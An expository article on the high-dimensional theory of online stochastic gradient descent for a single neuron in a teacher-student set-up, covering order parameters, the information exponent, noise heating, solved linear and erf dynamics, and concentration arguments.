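# How a single neuron learns from a stream of high-dimensional Gaussian data: the emergence of feature directions and the size of the weights

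## What is being trained, and why study one neuron on random data?

An artificial neuron is the basic unit of a neural network. It takes a vector x of d numbers, multiplies each by an adjustable number called a weight, and adds up the products. This sum is the inner product w·x, where w is the vector of weights. The neuron then applies a fixed function σ, called the activation, to give the output ŷ = σ(w·x). A common activation is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which returns z when z is positive and 0 otherwise. Training changes w in small steps to bring the outputs closer to given target values, called labels.

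Theorists have long studied a simplified version of this process, with one neuron, random inputs, and labels that depend on the input through a single hidden direction. In that setting they can follow the whole course of training with a few equations, which is far harder for a large network on real data.

### A teacher and a student

In this example, each input x has d = 10,000 coordinates, drawn independently from the standard Gaussian distribution, with mean 0 and variance 1. These inputs are isotropic, meaning they have the same variance in every direction. A fixed neuron, called the teacher, produces the labels y = σ(w*·x), where w* is a vector of length 1 called the hidden direction. The neuron being trained, called the student, starts from random weights.

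In this example, σ is the ReLU and w* points along the first coordinate axis. The label is then the first coordinate of x when that coordinate is positive, and 0 otherwise. The other 9,999 coordinates don't affect the label, but the student's starting weights don't favour the first coordinate over the rest. Placing w* on an axis loses no generality, because rotation doesn't change the Gaussian distribution.

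The experimenter knows w* in this set-up, and so can measure after every step how much of w points along it. Goldt, Advani and colleagues (2019), in *Dynamics of stochastic gradient descent for two-layer neural networks*, credit the classic equations for the set-up to a series of papers by the physicists Biehl, Schwarze, Saad, Solla and Riegler. In Goldt and colleagues' version, both the network being trained and the network that generates the labels have several neurons, and the labels include random noise. *Mesoscopic learning dynamics of extensive-width neural networks* (2026) applies the set-up to much wider networks, again with Gaussian inputs and one fresh example per step.

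### Random vectors in ten thousand dimensions

When the dimension d is large, Gaussian inputs x all lie close to the surface of one sphere. *Random Vectors in High Dimensions* (Vershynin, 2026) begins with this fact. The squared length of x is the sum of d squared coordinates. Each square has mean 1 and variance 2 (the fourth moment of a standard Gaussian is 3, and 3 − 1 = 2), so the sum has mean d and standard deviation √(2d). For d = 10,000, the squared length is 10,000 ± 141, a spread of 1.4 per cent, and the length is 100 ± 0.7. For d = 10, the squared length is 10 ± 4.5.

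By contrast, the component of x along any single direction varies substantially from one input to the next. For a fixed vector a, the projection a·x is a sum of independent Gaussians, so it is Gaussian with mean 0 and variance |a|². A typical input has a component of size about 1 along w* and a total length of about 100, so the part that determines the label makes up about one ten-thousandth of the input's squared length.

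Two random directions in high dimensions are almost perpendicular. If w* points along the first axis, the cosine of its angle with a random vector of length 1 is that vector's first coordinate. The squared coordinates add up to 1 and all have the same distribution, so each averages 1/d, and the cosine has typical size 1/√d, or 0.01 for d = 10,000. Vaswani, in *High Dim Prob & Lin Alg for ML*, gets the same order of magnitude from the regularity of the length. For this d, a cosine of 0.1 is ten standard deviations out and has probability below 10⁻²², so drawing random vectors is not a practical way to find a hidden direction.

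### One step of training

The squared loss on one example is ½(ŷ − y)². Its gradient with respect to the weights is (ŷ − y)σ′(w·x)x, where σ′ is the derivative of the activation (for the ReLU, 1 when w·x is positive and 0 when it is negative). Gradient descent steps against it:

w ← w − (η/d)(ŷ − y)σ′(w·x)x

The step size is η. Dividing by d offsets the squared length of x, so one step changes w·x by about η times the error, whatever the dimension.

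Suppose w has length 1 and a first coordinate of 0.01, as is typical of a random start, and η = 1. The next example has x₁ = 1.2 and w·x = 0.5. The label is 1.2, the prediction is 0.5 and the error is −0.7, so the step adds 0.00007x to the weights and moves the first weight from 0.01 to 0.010084. The whole step has length 0.00007 × 100 = 0.007, over eighty times the change in the first weight, and almost all of it is in directions unrelated to the label. When training works, it is because the movements along w* tend to add up, while the rest of each step points in a new random direction.

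Much of the theory uses the correlation loss, 1 − yŷ, instead of the squared loss. Its gradient is −yσ′(w·x)x, which does not contain the error. In the example above, the correlation loss adds 0.00012x to w, and it would add the same amount if the prediction were already 1.2, or 5. Apart from terms that do not depend on w, the squared loss is −yŷ + ½ŷ², so the two losses differ only by ½ŷ². For Gaussian inputs, the average of ½ŷ² depends only on the length of w. The two losses therefore have the same average landscape if an algorithm holds that length fixed. If the length is free, only the squared loss penalises large outputs.

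### Fresh examples or the same ones again

Engineers usually collect a fixed dataset and go through it many times to reduce the average error on that dataset, called the empirical risk. Online gradient descent, or one-pass stochastic gradient descent (SGD), uses each example for only one update. *Phase diagram of Stochastic Gradient Descent in high-dimensional two-layer neural networks* (2022) describes this as minimising the population risk directly, meaning the average error over all inputs that the distribution could produce. The number of steps equals the number of examples, so a single count measures both computing time and data.

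In the worked example, the step adds 0.00007x to w. If the same x comes back, its projection has risen by 0.00007 × 10,000 = 0.7, so the prediction has gone from 0.5 to 1.2, which is exactly the label. Predictions on other examples have hardly improved. A fresh example cannot already have been fitted this way, because the current weights depend only on past inputs. The new x is therefore independent of them, and w·x is exactly Gaussian. The theory of online training relies on this independence. However, *Survey on algorithms for multi-index models* (Bruna and Hsu, 2025) describes cases in which reusing a batch extracts information from the labels that a single pass misses.

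### The numbers that describe the weights

Two numbers capture most of what matters about the student's 10,000 weights. The overlap m = w·w* is the component of w along the hidden direction, and q = |w|² is the squared length of w. The part of w perpendicular to w* has squared length r² = q − m². Dividing the overlap by the length of w gives the alignment ρ = m/√q, the cosine of the angle between w and w*. At the start of the example, m = 0.01, q = 1, r² = 0.9999 and ρ = 0.01. A student with w = 2w* would have m = 2, q = 4, r² = 0 and ρ = 1. It would point in exactly the right direction, but all its predictions would be twice as large as they should be.

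These numbers suffice because the student's output depends on x only through w·x, and the label only through w*·x. The two projections are jointly Gaussian, with variances q and 1 and covariance m, so m and q determine the average loss. In the limit of large d, they also obey closed equations. For a linear neuron, with σ(z) = z, the average squared loss is ½[(m − 1)² + r²]. The first term is the error along the hidden direction, and the second is the error from the part of w perpendicular to it.

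A target that depends on the input through one direction, like this one, is called a single-index model. A multi-index model depends on a few directions, as the product x₁x₂ does. The link function maps the projection to the label, and it can differ from the student's activation.

Weak recovery is a precise test of whether training has produced more alignment than chance would. It requires the alignment to stay above some fixed positive constant as d grows. An algorithm that always ended at 10/√d would improve tenfold on a random start and still fail, because 10/√d shrinks to zero. Ben Arous, Gheissari and Jagannath (2020), in *Online Stochastic Gradient Descent on Non-Convex Losses from High-Dimensional Inference*, use weak recovery to mark the end of a "search" phase, after which a faster "descent" phase takes the alignment towards 1. *From Information to Generative Exponent* (2025) also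 cites work that treats weak recovery as the computational bottleneck for single-index targets.

Each step changes m and q by amounts of order 1/d, so a visible change takes a number of steps proportional to d. The natural measure of training progress is therefore the rescaled time t, the number of examples divided by d. With d = 10,000, t = 3 means 30,000 examples.

Papers use different conventions, which can look like disagreements. Goldt and colleagues let the weight vectors have length of order √d and divide by √d inside the neuron. This gives the same training, and their R and Q correspond to m and q. Ben Arous and colleagues omit the factor ½ from the squared loss, so their step size δ corresponds to η = 2δ. They also use spherical SGD, which resets w to length 1 after every step and so keeps q = 1. SGD without this reset is called vanilla SGD.

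### Hermite polynomials and the information exponent

How hard the hidden direction is to find depends on the shape of the link function, and Hermite polynomials express that dependence. The first four are

1, z, z² − 1, z³ − 3z.

The Hermite polynomials begin 1, z, z² − 1, z³ − 3z. For a standard Gaussian z, the product of any two different ones averages to zero. For instance, z(z³ − 3z) = z⁴ − 3z² has average 3 − 3 = 0. Dividing the degree-k polynomial by √(k!) gives it an average square of 1, and the normalised versions h₀, h₁, h₂, … serve as perpendicular axes for functions. Any link function f for which f(z)² has a finite average is a sum of terms uₖhₖ(z), where uₖ is the average of f(z)hₖ(z).

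The information exponent k is the degree of the first non-zero term in this sum, excluding the constant term, which carries no information about direction. The table gives the averages that determine k, without the normalising factors.

| Link function | Average of f(z)·z | Average of f(z)·(z² − 1) | Average of f(z)·(z³ − 3z) | Exponent k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| z | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| ReLU | 1/2 | 0.40 | 0 | 1 |
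| z² | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| z³ | 3 | 0 | 6 | 1 |
| z³ − 3z | 0 | 0 | 6 | 3 |

The last two rows show that the exponent is not the same as a polynomial's degree. The cube contains a linear part, since z³ = (z³ − 3z) + 3z, and subtracting 3z removes it. A plot doesn't reveal the exponent either. The function z²e^(−z²) looks like a flattened parabola near zero, but *Improved high-dimensional estimation with Langevin dynamics and stochastic weight averaging* (2026) lists its exponent as 4. The factor e^(−z²) turns the Gaussian weighting into that of a Gaussian with variance 1/3, for which z⁴ and z² have the same average, so the degree-2 term cancels.

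A random start has m close to 0, where the landscape is flattest, and a higher exponent makes it flatter there. Bruna and Hsu show that, for a student and teacher with the same activation and length 1, the average of the product yŷ is the sum of uₖ²mᵏ over all k. The landscape therefore depends only on m, and the lowest power dominates near m = 0. If the link function is h₁, h₂ or h₃ alone, the slope at m = 0.01 is 1, 0.02 or 0.0003, respectively. Ben Arous and colleagues define the exponent as the order of the first non-zero derivative of the average loss at m = 0. They show that the number of examples spherical SGD needs grows from about d for k = 1 to about d^(k−1) for k ≥ 3, up to logarithmic factors.

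The student's activation also has to contain the right term, because when it differs from the link function, the product of the two functions' coefficients replaces uₖ². Ben Arous and colleagues give an extreme example, with labels z² − 1 and a linear student. Every product is then zero, so the average loss is the same in all directions, and the weights move randomly without ever aligning with w*.

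### Why anyone studies a single neuron

There are simpler ways to find w* than training a neuron. For the ReLU teacher, averaging yx over the data gives a vector that points along w*, and Bruna and Hsu show that this works with many more than d examples whenever the link function has a non-zero average slope. The neuron is interesting because gradient descent is a generic procedure, also used to train large networks, and no part of it refers to a hidden direction. When the weights turn towards w* anyway, the neuron has found a useful feature of the data by itself, which machine-learning researchers call feature learning.

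A fixed feature map, by contrast, is a set of functions of the input chosen in advance, and training adjusts only the weights in their sum. *On the Power and Limitations of Random Features for Understanding Neural Networks* (Yehudai and Shamir, 2019) works out the simplest case, in which the target is w*·x and the features are r random projections of x. Any weighted sum of these features is a projection of x onto a vector in the span of the r random directions. If r ≤ d/2, that span almost certainly misses much of w*, and the mean squared error is then at least 1/4, compared with 1 for always answering 0. With d = 10,000, even 5,000 random features are not enough, whereas one trainable neuron can represent the target exactly.

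Their main theorem replaces the linear target with a ReLU neuron and reaches a much stronger conclusion, that either the number of random features or the size of their coefficients must grow exponentially with d. But the target is extreme, with weights of length d³ and a constant of up to about 6d⁴ added inside the ReLU. The theorem does not show that a ReLU neuron of length 1 is this hard for random features, and the same paper proves that over-parameterised networks that behave like random features learn low-degree polynomials. For moderate targets, a fixed map is still less efficient, because it must cover all directions in advance while a trained neuron can move to the one that matters. *The Geometry of Statistical Feature Learning in Mean-Field Langevin Dynamics* (2026) uses index models because the direction is not built into the features, so an improvement in the error rate must come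 from the training dynamics.

Real data are not Gaussian noise, but some of the model's behavior carries over to other distributions. *Universality of high-dimensional scaling limits of stochastic gradient descent* (2025) finds that, from a random Gaussian start, summary statistics such as m and q follow the same limiting path when the coordinates of x are independent draws from other distributions with mean 0 and variance 1. Independence and equal variance are still strong assumptions. *Learning a Single Index Model from Anisotropic Data with Vanilla Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Braun, Minh and Imaizumi, 2025) points out that unequal variances are common in applications and change how many examples training needs.

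### Direction and length

This literature addresses two questions. The first is how many examples it takes for the direction to emerge, meaning for ρ to climb from 1/√d to a value that no longer depends on d, and which properties of the link function, the loss and the step size determine that number.

The other question is when the length stays bounded. Many analyses avoid it by using spherical SGD, which fixes q. Ordinary training does not, and *Limitations of SGD for Multi-Index Models Beyond Statistical Queries* (2026) notes that spherical SGD can fail to capture the behaviour of standard SGD in some settings. When the length is free, it also affects the alignment. Braun and colleagues found this for a ReLU neuron under the correlation loss, and had to control both together.

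The weights may grow too large because each step adds its own squared length to q, and that contribution is never negative. In the worked example it was 0.007² = 0.000049, so 10,000 steps of that size would add about 0.5 to a squared length that started at 1. This effect, called noise heating, grows with η². Under the squared loss, an output that is too large produces an error that pushes it back down, but the correlation loss has no such restoring term.

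## How do d weights reduce to two numbers?

Online gradient descent changes all d weights at every step, but the changes in m and q follow from a short calculation. *On-Line Learning Theory of Soft Committee Machines with Correlated Hidden Units* (Inoue, Park and Okada) gives this calculation step by step for networks with several neurons, and a single neuron is the simplest case. Let z = w·x be the student's projection of the input, z* = w*·x the teacher's, and e = σ(z) − y the prediction error. The update is w ← w − (η/d) e σ′(z) x.

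### One update

The inner product of the update with w* gives the change in the overlap:

Δm = −(η/d) e σ′(z) z*

The squared length of a sum of two vectors is the sum of their squared lengths plus twice their inner product, so

Δq = −(2η/d) e σ′(z) z + (η²/d²) e² σ′(z)² |x|²

The last term is the squared length of the step. Because |x|² is close to d, this term is about (η²/d) e² σ′(z)², the same order in d as the term before it. Successive steps are nearly perpendicular, so their squared lengths add as in Pythagoras's theorem. The rescaled time t advances by 1 every d steps, and over those steps d squared lengths of order 1/d add up to a contribution to q that does not shrink as d grows. This contribution is the noise heating of q. The overlap has no such term because the inner product with w* is linear in the step.

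In the earlier ReLU example, with d = 10,000 and η = 1, the step raises m by 0.000084. It raises q by 0.00007 through the first term and 0.000049 through the second.

The next step is to average over the new example while holding the current weights fixed. One update takes a time 1/d, so dividing the average change by 1/d gives

dm/dt = −η E[e σ′(z) z*]

dq/dt = −2η E[e σ′(z) z] + η² E[e² σ′(z)²]

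For the ReLU student at its random start, where q = 1 and m is close to 0, these averages give dm/dt ≈ 1/4 and dq/dt ≈ −1/4 at η = 1. The average step therefore adds only 0.000025 to m and subtracts the same amount from q, whereas the single step above raised both by several times that amount. Over thousands of steps, the random parts largely cancel. Goldt and colleagues proved this for smooth, bounded activations.

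For other losses, the only change is that the derivative of the loss with respect to z replaces e σ′(z). For the correlation loss, that derivative is −y σ′(z). Goldt and colleagues also define the error as student minus teacher, but their main text prints the terms linear in η with a plus sign. The explicit version in their supplement agrees with the signs used here.

### Why the averages depend only on m and q

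Each average runs over 10,000 input coordinates, but x enters only through z and z*, and m and q fix the joint Gaussian distribution of these two. A pair with exactly this distribution is

z = m z* + r g,

where g is a standard Gaussian independent of z*, and r² = q − m² as before. Every average is therefore an integral over two ordinary Gaussian variables in which m and r appear as constants. Two students with the same m and q may differ in all their other coordinates and still have the same averages. The right-hand sides are functions of m and q alone, so the two equations form a closed system. Physicists call such quantities order parameters, by analogy with the few numbers that describe a magnet made of very many atoms.

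The argument needs x to be independent of w, which holds only for fresh examples. When examples repeat, the weights already depend on the inputs they meet again, as Saad (2001) describes in *The Theory of On-Line Learning*. The joint distribution of the projections is then no longer Gaussian in general, and it changes during training. Coolen and Saad had to follow that whole distribution alongside the overlaps, and they used dynamical replica theory, a technique from statistical physics, to close the equations.

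Equal variance in every direction matters too, since otherwise the variance of z is not proportional to |w|². The common value is unimportant, because changing it from 1 to v only multiplies the overlaps and the step size by v, as West and Saad (1997) point out in *On-line learning with adaptive back-propagation in two-layer networks*.

### The linear neuron, solved completely

For σ(z) = z the averages take one line each. Suppose the labels contain noise, y = z* + sζ, where ζ is a standard Gaussian independent of everything else and s sets the size of the noise. The error is e = z − z* − sζ, and therefore

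E[e z*] = m − 1,  E[e z] = q − m,  E[e²] = q − 2m + 1 + s².

The combination D = q − 2m + 1 is the squared distance between w and w*, and twice the average loss on noiseless labels. The two equations become

dm/dt = η(1 − m)

dq/dt = −2η(q − m) + η²(D + s²)

Subtracting twice the first from the second leaves an equation in D alone:

dD/dt = −η(2 − η)D + η²s²

For step sizes between 0 and 2 the solution is

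D(t) = D∞ + (D₀ − D∞) exp(−η(2 − η)t), with D∞ = ηs²/(2 − η),

where D₀ is the starting value. The overlap follows m(t) = 1 − (1 − m₀) exp(−ηt).

The factor η(2 − η) comes from how a step changes the component of w − w* along x. Without noise, and with |x|² = d, the step removes a fraction η of this component. At η = 1 it removes the whole component, so the student's output on the current example is exactly correct. At η = 2 it flips the component's sign and leaves the distance to w* unchanged, and at larger η the distance grows. The squared component is multiplied by (1 − η)² and averages D/d before the step, so D decreases by η(2 − η)D/d per step on average.

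The table shows D as training proceeds, starting from a random weight vector of length 1 with m₀ = 0, so D₀ = 2. The noise has standard deviation s = 0.2, one fifth that of the clean label.

| Time t | Examples at d = 10,000 | D for η = 0.5 | D for η = 1 | D for η = 1.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2.000 | 2.000 | 2.000 |
| 1 | 10,000 | 0.952 | 0.761 | 1.785 |
| 2 | 20,000 | 0.457 | 0.305 | 1.608 |
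| 5 | 50,000 | 0.060 | 0.053 | 1.240 |
| 10 | 100,000 | 0.014 | 0.040 | 0.945 |
| 20 | 200,000 | 0.013 | 0.040 | 0.788 |
| ∞ | ∞ | 0.013 | 0.040 | 0.760 |

The step size η = 1 gives the fastest start, and η = 0.5 overtakes it later because its final D is only a third as large. The last column looks like a failure to learn, but the overlap with w* is in fact growing fastest there. At t = 2 it has reached 0.98, against 0.86 for η = 1 and 0.63 for η = 0.5. What remains is the perpendicular part, which obeys

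dr²/dt = −2ηr² + η²(D + s²).

The second term comes from the squared steps, and for η = 1.9 it nearly cancels the first. The alignment ρ at t = 2 is therefore only 0.61 for η = 1.9, compared with 0.85 for η = 1 and 0.74 for η = 0.5. Weights that are too long can have a large overlap and still point in a poor direction.

The average final loss, apart from the noise in the labels, is D∞/2 = ηs²/(4 − 2η). Goldt and colleagues get the same expression from their formula for linear networks with any number of neurons, which they derived for small noise. For a single neuron, the expression holds for any noise level because the equation for D is linear. Their general formula also matched single training runs with d = 784, η = 0.05 and s = 0.01.

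Replacing |x|² by d has very little effect here. For Gaussian inputs, the average of (v·x)²|x|² is exactly (d + 2)|v|² for any fixed vector v, so the expected value of D follows the same recursion in any dimension, except that the decay rate is η(2 − η) − 2η²/d. At d = 10,000 and η = 1, the rate is 0.9998 instead of 1.

The equation also gives the step size that makes D fall fastest at each moment, η = D/(D + s²). This is close to 1 at the start, when most of the error comes from the student's weights, and small near the end, when most of it comes from noise. With this rule dD/dt = −D²/(D + s²), and D eventually decreases as s²/t, or s²d/n after n examples. Least squares on the same n examples has the same accuracy when n is much larger than d. In the setting of the table, the rule brings D down to 0.003 at t = 20, compared with 0.013 for a constant η = 0.5. Saad warns that this greedy choice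 can be useless in some phases of training a network with several neurons. The review instead maximises the total fall in error over a time window, with the equations of motion as constraints.

### The equations of 1995

The method comes from statistical physics. In *Learning by on-line gradient descent*, Biehl and Schwarze (1995) derived deterministic equations for the order parameters in the limit of large d and studied them analytically and numerically. They first considered a single neuron with an S-shaped activation, learning from a teacher of the same kind. The neuron's error decays exponentially with the number of examples if the step size is small enough, but perfect learning is impossible above a critical step size. They then studied networks with a hidden layer and found further effects due to symmetries among the neurons.

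Saad and Solla, in *On-Line Learning in Multilayer Neural Networks*, solved the problem for any number K of student neurons and any number M of teacher neurons, with outputs that simply add up the neurons' activations. The overlaps then form matrices, and the number of equations grows as K² + KM, which gives two for a single student and a single teacher. The hard part was to evaluate the Gaussian averages. Saad and Solla did so in closed form for the activation

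σ(z) = erf(z/√2),

a smooth curve that rises from −1 to 1, with slope √(2/π) ≈ 0.80 at zero. For positive z its value is the probability that a standard Gaussian falls between −z and z.

With one neuron on each side and a teacher of length 1, their formula for the average loss on noiseless labels reduces to

ε = (1/π) [ arcsin(q/(1 + q)) + π/6 − 2 arcsin( m/√(2(1 + q)) ) ].

A student with zero weights has ε = 1/6, which is half the average squared label. A student with w = w* has m = q = 1, so the three terms are π/6 + π/6 − π/3 and the error is zero.

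The equations of motion for this neuron are longer. Goldt and colleagues print them for a teacher of any length and for noisy labels, repeating a calculation by Biehl and Schwarze. For a teacher of length 1 the overlap obeys

dm/dt = [2η/(π(1 + q))] · [ (1 + q − m²)/√(2 + 2q − m²) − m/√(1 + 2q) ]

and the squared norm obeys

dq/dt = [4η/(π(1 + q))] · [ m/√(2 + 2q − m²) − q/√(1 + 2q) ] + η²H,

where H is the average of the squared error times σ′(z)²:

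H = [4/(π²√(1 + 2q))] · [ arcsin( (1 + 2q − 2m²)/(2(1 + 2q − m²)) ) − 2 arcsin( m/√(2(1 + 3q)(1 + 2q − m²)) ) + arcsin( q/(1 + 3q) ) ] + 2s²/(π√(1 + 2q)).

At m = q = 1, all three arcsines in H equal arcsin(1/4). The middle one has a factor of −2, so they cancel and only the label noise contributes to H.

### A trajectory from small random weights

Suppose the student starts with length 0.1 in a random direction, so that q = 0.01 and, for d = 10,000, m is about 0.001. Numerical integration of the equations with η = 1 and no label noise gives approximately these values:

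| Time t | Overlap m | Squared norm q | Alignment ρ | Average loss ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.169 |
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.19 | 0.76 | 0.081 |
| 5 | 0.75 | 0.59 | 0.98 | 0.009 |
| 10 | 0.89 | 0.80 | 0.998 | 0.0015 |

The overlap m rises from the first step. Near zero weights, dm/dt is about 0.45η whatever the value of m, because the erf function has a linear part and hence information exponent 1. The student passes its initial overlap of 0.001 within the first few dozen examples. Meanwhile, noise heating adds about 0.21η² per unit of time to q, mostly in useless directions. Both m and the heated part of q at first grow in proportion to t, so the alignment rises roughly as √t. The heating later shrinks as the errors do.

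The direction settles well before the length. At t = 5 the alignment is 0.98, but the weights have about three quarters of the teacher's length, rising to about 97 per cent at t = 20. Close to w*, the error in length decays at a rate of 0.12η, while the squared perpendicular part decays at η(0.735 − 0.181η), which is 0.55 for η = 1. The inputs most informative about the length have a large projection on w*, where the erf curve is almost flat, so they produce small gradients.

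The second rate reaches zero at η = π√15/3 ≈ 4.06, which explains the critical step size that Biehl and Schwarze found. Above this value, any small perpendicular part grows. Goldt and colleagues quote a general formula for the largest step size that guarantees convergence, and it gives the same value for one neuron. The weights don't necessarily grow without bound above this step size, because the erf neuron's output never exceeds 1 in absolute value.

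With noisy labels, the student keeps a small perpendicular part for as long as η stays constant. Goldt and colleagues calculate the remaining loss to first order in s². For a teacher of length 1 it is

5ηs² / [2√3 (5π − √15 η)].

For small η this is about 0.092ηs², roughly a third of the linear neuron's 0.25ηs². The gap is wider at η = 1, where the values are 0.12s² and 0.5s². The slope of the erf function is at most 0.8 and much smaller for large projections, so a given label error moves the weights less than in the linear neuron.

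### Comparisons with simulation

Saad and Solla's curves come from integrating the equations. Their example is a network of three neurons learning from a teacher with three, at η = 0.1. They drew the initial squared lengths uniformly between 0 and 0.5, and the initial overlaps with the teacher between 0 and 10⁻¹². Random overlaps are of order 1/√d, so 10⁻¹² corresponds to an input dimension of about 10²⁴. Starting with such small overlaps would make almost no difference for a single erf neuron, but with several neurons it lengthens the plateau they must leave before they specialise.

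Barber, Saad and Sollich (1996), in *Finite-size effects in on-line learning of multilayer neural networks*, tested how well the equations describe networks of realistic size. They calculated the leading correction, which is proportional to η/d for small η, and compared it with simulations at d = 10 and η = 0.1. Their student had two neurons and their teacher one. They estimate that, without a plateau, the correction to the average loss stays below 10 per cent once d exceeds about 25η, but that d must exceed about 50,000η for the same accuracy when the two student neurons start out almost interchangeable. The theory is therefore weakest where a small random difference decides which neuron takes on which role, which cannot happen with one neuron.

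Inoue and colleagues simulated two-neuron networks at d = 1,000 from random initial weights, and the curves supported the theory. They divided the loss by a noise variance of 0.05, so their step size of 0.01 corresponds to η = 0.2 here. Goldt and colleagues also used η = 0.2, with d = 784 and a four-neuron teacher, and found very good agreement between the equations and a single run of SGD.

Theorists still work with this set-up, for instance in the 2026 paper on networks of extensive width. Saad's 2001 review lists natural gradient descent and momentum-based training among the algorithms that physicists had analysed with the 1995 method.

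### Small steps and gradient flow

A different picture of training ignores the randomness and lets the weights slide continuously downhill on the average loss. This is called gradient flow, and the equations contain it as a limiting case. If the step size is small, the natural clock is τ = ηt. Dividing both equations by η gives

dm/dτ = −E[e σ′(z) z*]

dq/dτ = −2E[e σ′(z) z] + η E[e² σ′(z)²]

As η goes to zero, the last term disappears, and m and q move exactly as they do when w follows dw/dτ = −∇L(w), where L is the average loss. Along that path L never increases, and for the linear neuron D falls to zero as exp(−2τ), whatever the noise in the labels.

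With a finite step size, a linear student placed exactly at w* moves away from it until D reaches ηs²/(2 − η), because every noisy label pushes it in a random direction. The decay rate is also η(2 − η) instead of the 2η predicted by gradient flow, which is 5 per cent lower at η = 0.1 and 50 per cent lower at η = 1.

Small steps require many more examples, though, when each step uses a fresh one. Without label noise, reducing D a hundredfold at d = 10,000 takes about 46,000 examples with η = 1, about 242,000 with η = 0.1 and about 2.3 million with η = 0.01. This difference does not appear in gradient flow alone, because τ does not measure the number of examples.

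In *Dynamics of On-Line Gradient Descent Learning for Multilayer Neural Networks*, Saad and Solla dropped the η² terms and solved for the plateau of the three-neuron network. This predicted inner products of 0.2 between different student neurons, which agreed with the full equations at η = 0.1. But the squared lengths of the neurons' weight vectors were larger than predicted, by an amount that increased with η. The excess came from the part of each weight vector perpendicular to all the teacher's directions. West and Saad found the same pattern over a wide range of step sizes. On the plateau, the overlaps with the teacher hardly changed with η, while the squared lengths rose rapidly.

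## Why do random single-example steps follow a smooth curve, and what do bounded inputs contribute?

The equations for m and q describe average steps, but a real run takes one random step at a time. When d is large, the run stays close to the equations because each step is small and the random parts of different steps are uncorrelated. A proof must rule out steps or weights so large that the randomness no longer averages out. The simplest way is to assume that inputs and activations are bounded.

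### How the random parts cancel

Let a be the derivative of the loss with respect to z = w·x. For the squared loss, a = e σ′(z). Each step adds −(η/d) a x to the weights and −(η/d) a z* to the overlap.

For the ReLU student at its random start, with η = 1, the product a z* has mean −0.25 and standard deviation 0.74. The average change in m is therefore 0.25/d, and the random part is about three times as large.

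The random part of each step is the change minus its average given the current weights. It averages zero whatever happened in earlier steps, so the random parts of different steps are uncorrelated and their variances add. Their running sum is called a martingale. After t·d steps, this sum has a standard deviation of about 0.74√(t/d), while the average parts add up to 0.25t. The table shows both sums over the first d examples, with the rates held at their starting values.

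| Dimension d | Average change in m per step | Random part per step | Sum of average parts | Sum of random parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0025 | 0.0074 | 0.25 | 0.074 |
| 10,000 | 0.000025 | 0.000074 | 0.25 | 0.0074 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.00000025 | 0.00000074 | 0.25 | 0.00074 |

In every dimension d, the sum of the average parts exceeds the typical size of the sum of the random parts after about nine steps. A larger d fits more steps into the same stretch of the curve, but it does not make each step less noisy relative to its average.

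In the change of q, the term linear in η behaves like the change in m. The other term is the squared length of the step, (η²/d²) a² |x|², and its random part also adds up to order √(t/d). Replacing |x|² by d in this term ignores a deviation of typical size √(2d), but this causes a much smaller error than ignoring the randomness of a. Over t·d steps, the random part of the error adds up to order √t/d. The error also has an average effect of order t/d, because a large projection z increases both a² and |x|². For the ReLU student at d = 10,000, η = 1 and t = 1, the random part changes q by about 0.0002 and the average effect changes it by about 0.0001.

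Small errors can also grow, because once m and q have left the curve, the next average step has a slightly wrong size. If the rates dm/dt and dq/dt change by at most L times the displacement, the gap after time t is at most about e^(Lt) times the accumulated random part, √(t/d). The constant L depends on the neuron and the step size, but not on d. The gap therefore vanishes as d grows with t fixed, but for fixed d the bound is not useful once t is much larger than log d.

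### Bounded inputs

The simplest bounded inputs have coordinates that are +1 or −1 with equal probability. Every such input has |x|² = d, so a step has length η|a|/√d and the correction to the heating disappears. Valeyre's exact calculation for a linear neuron (*Critical step size of stochastic gradient descent for a linear neuron*, 2026) shows that this correction replaces d by d + κ − 1, where κ is the fourth moment of a coordinate, equal to 1 for ±1 inputs and 3 for Gaussian ones.

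Even with a cap on |x|, a step can be large because a can be large. For a linear neuron with noiseless labels, a = (w − w*)·x, which can reach √d |w − w*| if x points along w − w*. The step then has length η|w − w*|, the same order as the whole remaining error, while a typical step is shorter by a factor of √d. So with bounded inputs, no example can move the weights by more than a fixed multiple of the current error, but we still have to show in the averaging argument that examples causing steps this large are very rare.

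With bounded coordinates, w·x is no longer exactly Gaussian, but it is close to Gaussian when w spreads its length over many coordinates. If w* points along the first axis and x has ±1 coordinates, w*·x takes only two values, and a ReLU teacher produces only the labels 0 and 1. Gheissari and Jagannath therefore assume in *Universality of high-dimensional scaling limits of stochastic gradient descent* that no coordinate of the starting weights or of the hidden vectors is much larger than 1/√d (at most d^(−1/2+ζ) for some ζ below 1/8). Most of their proof shows that training keeps the weights spread out in this way for any number of steps proportional to d. They also give a counterexample in phase retrieval, where the labels do not reveal the sign of w*·x. If the starting weights are aligned with a few coordinates, non-Gaussian inputs lead to a different limiting path.

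### Bounded activations and gradients

For an erf student and an erf teacher without label noise, |a| never exceeds 0.98, whatever the weights are, because σ(z) and y lie between −1 and 1 and σ′(z) shrinks as σ(z) approaches either limit. Since |x| is close to √d, every step is shorter than about η/√d, or 0.01η at d = 10,000.

For a ReLU neuron under the squared loss, |a| has no such bound, because the error grows with z. Under the correlation loss, a = −yσ′(z), so |a| is at most |y| for a ReLU neuron. Bounded labels then cap every step, even if the weights are very long.

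A cap |a| ≤ G limits how fast the weights can grow, but not how far. Since E|z| is at most √q, the equation for q gives

dq/dt ≤ 2ηG√q + η²G².

For large q, the length √q can therefore grow no faster than about ηG per unit of time, so q stays finite over any fixed period but can increase forever. Without a cap on a, the possible growth of q depends on how fast a grows with z. For a linear or ReLU neuron under the squared loss, the average of a² grows in proportion to q, so q can grow at most exponentially. For steeper activations, the average of a² grows faster than q, and the solution of the equation may become infinite at a finite time.

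### Gaussian inputs have no hard cap

A Gaussian input can have any length, but extreme lengths are so rare that training never meets them. Barzilai and Shamir prove a bound in *Limitations of SGD for Multi-Index Models Beyond Statistical Queries* that holds for all inputs in a run of T steps at once. They need it for lower bounds on how many examples SGD requires. For inputs with average squared length d, it states that with probability at least 1 − δ, every one of the T inputs satisfies

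| |x|² − d | ≤ K² ( √(d log(2T/δ)) + log(2T/δ) ),

where the constant K describes how heavy the tails of |x|² are. The proof bounds the probability that a single input violates the inequality by δ/T and then adds up these probabilities over the T steps.

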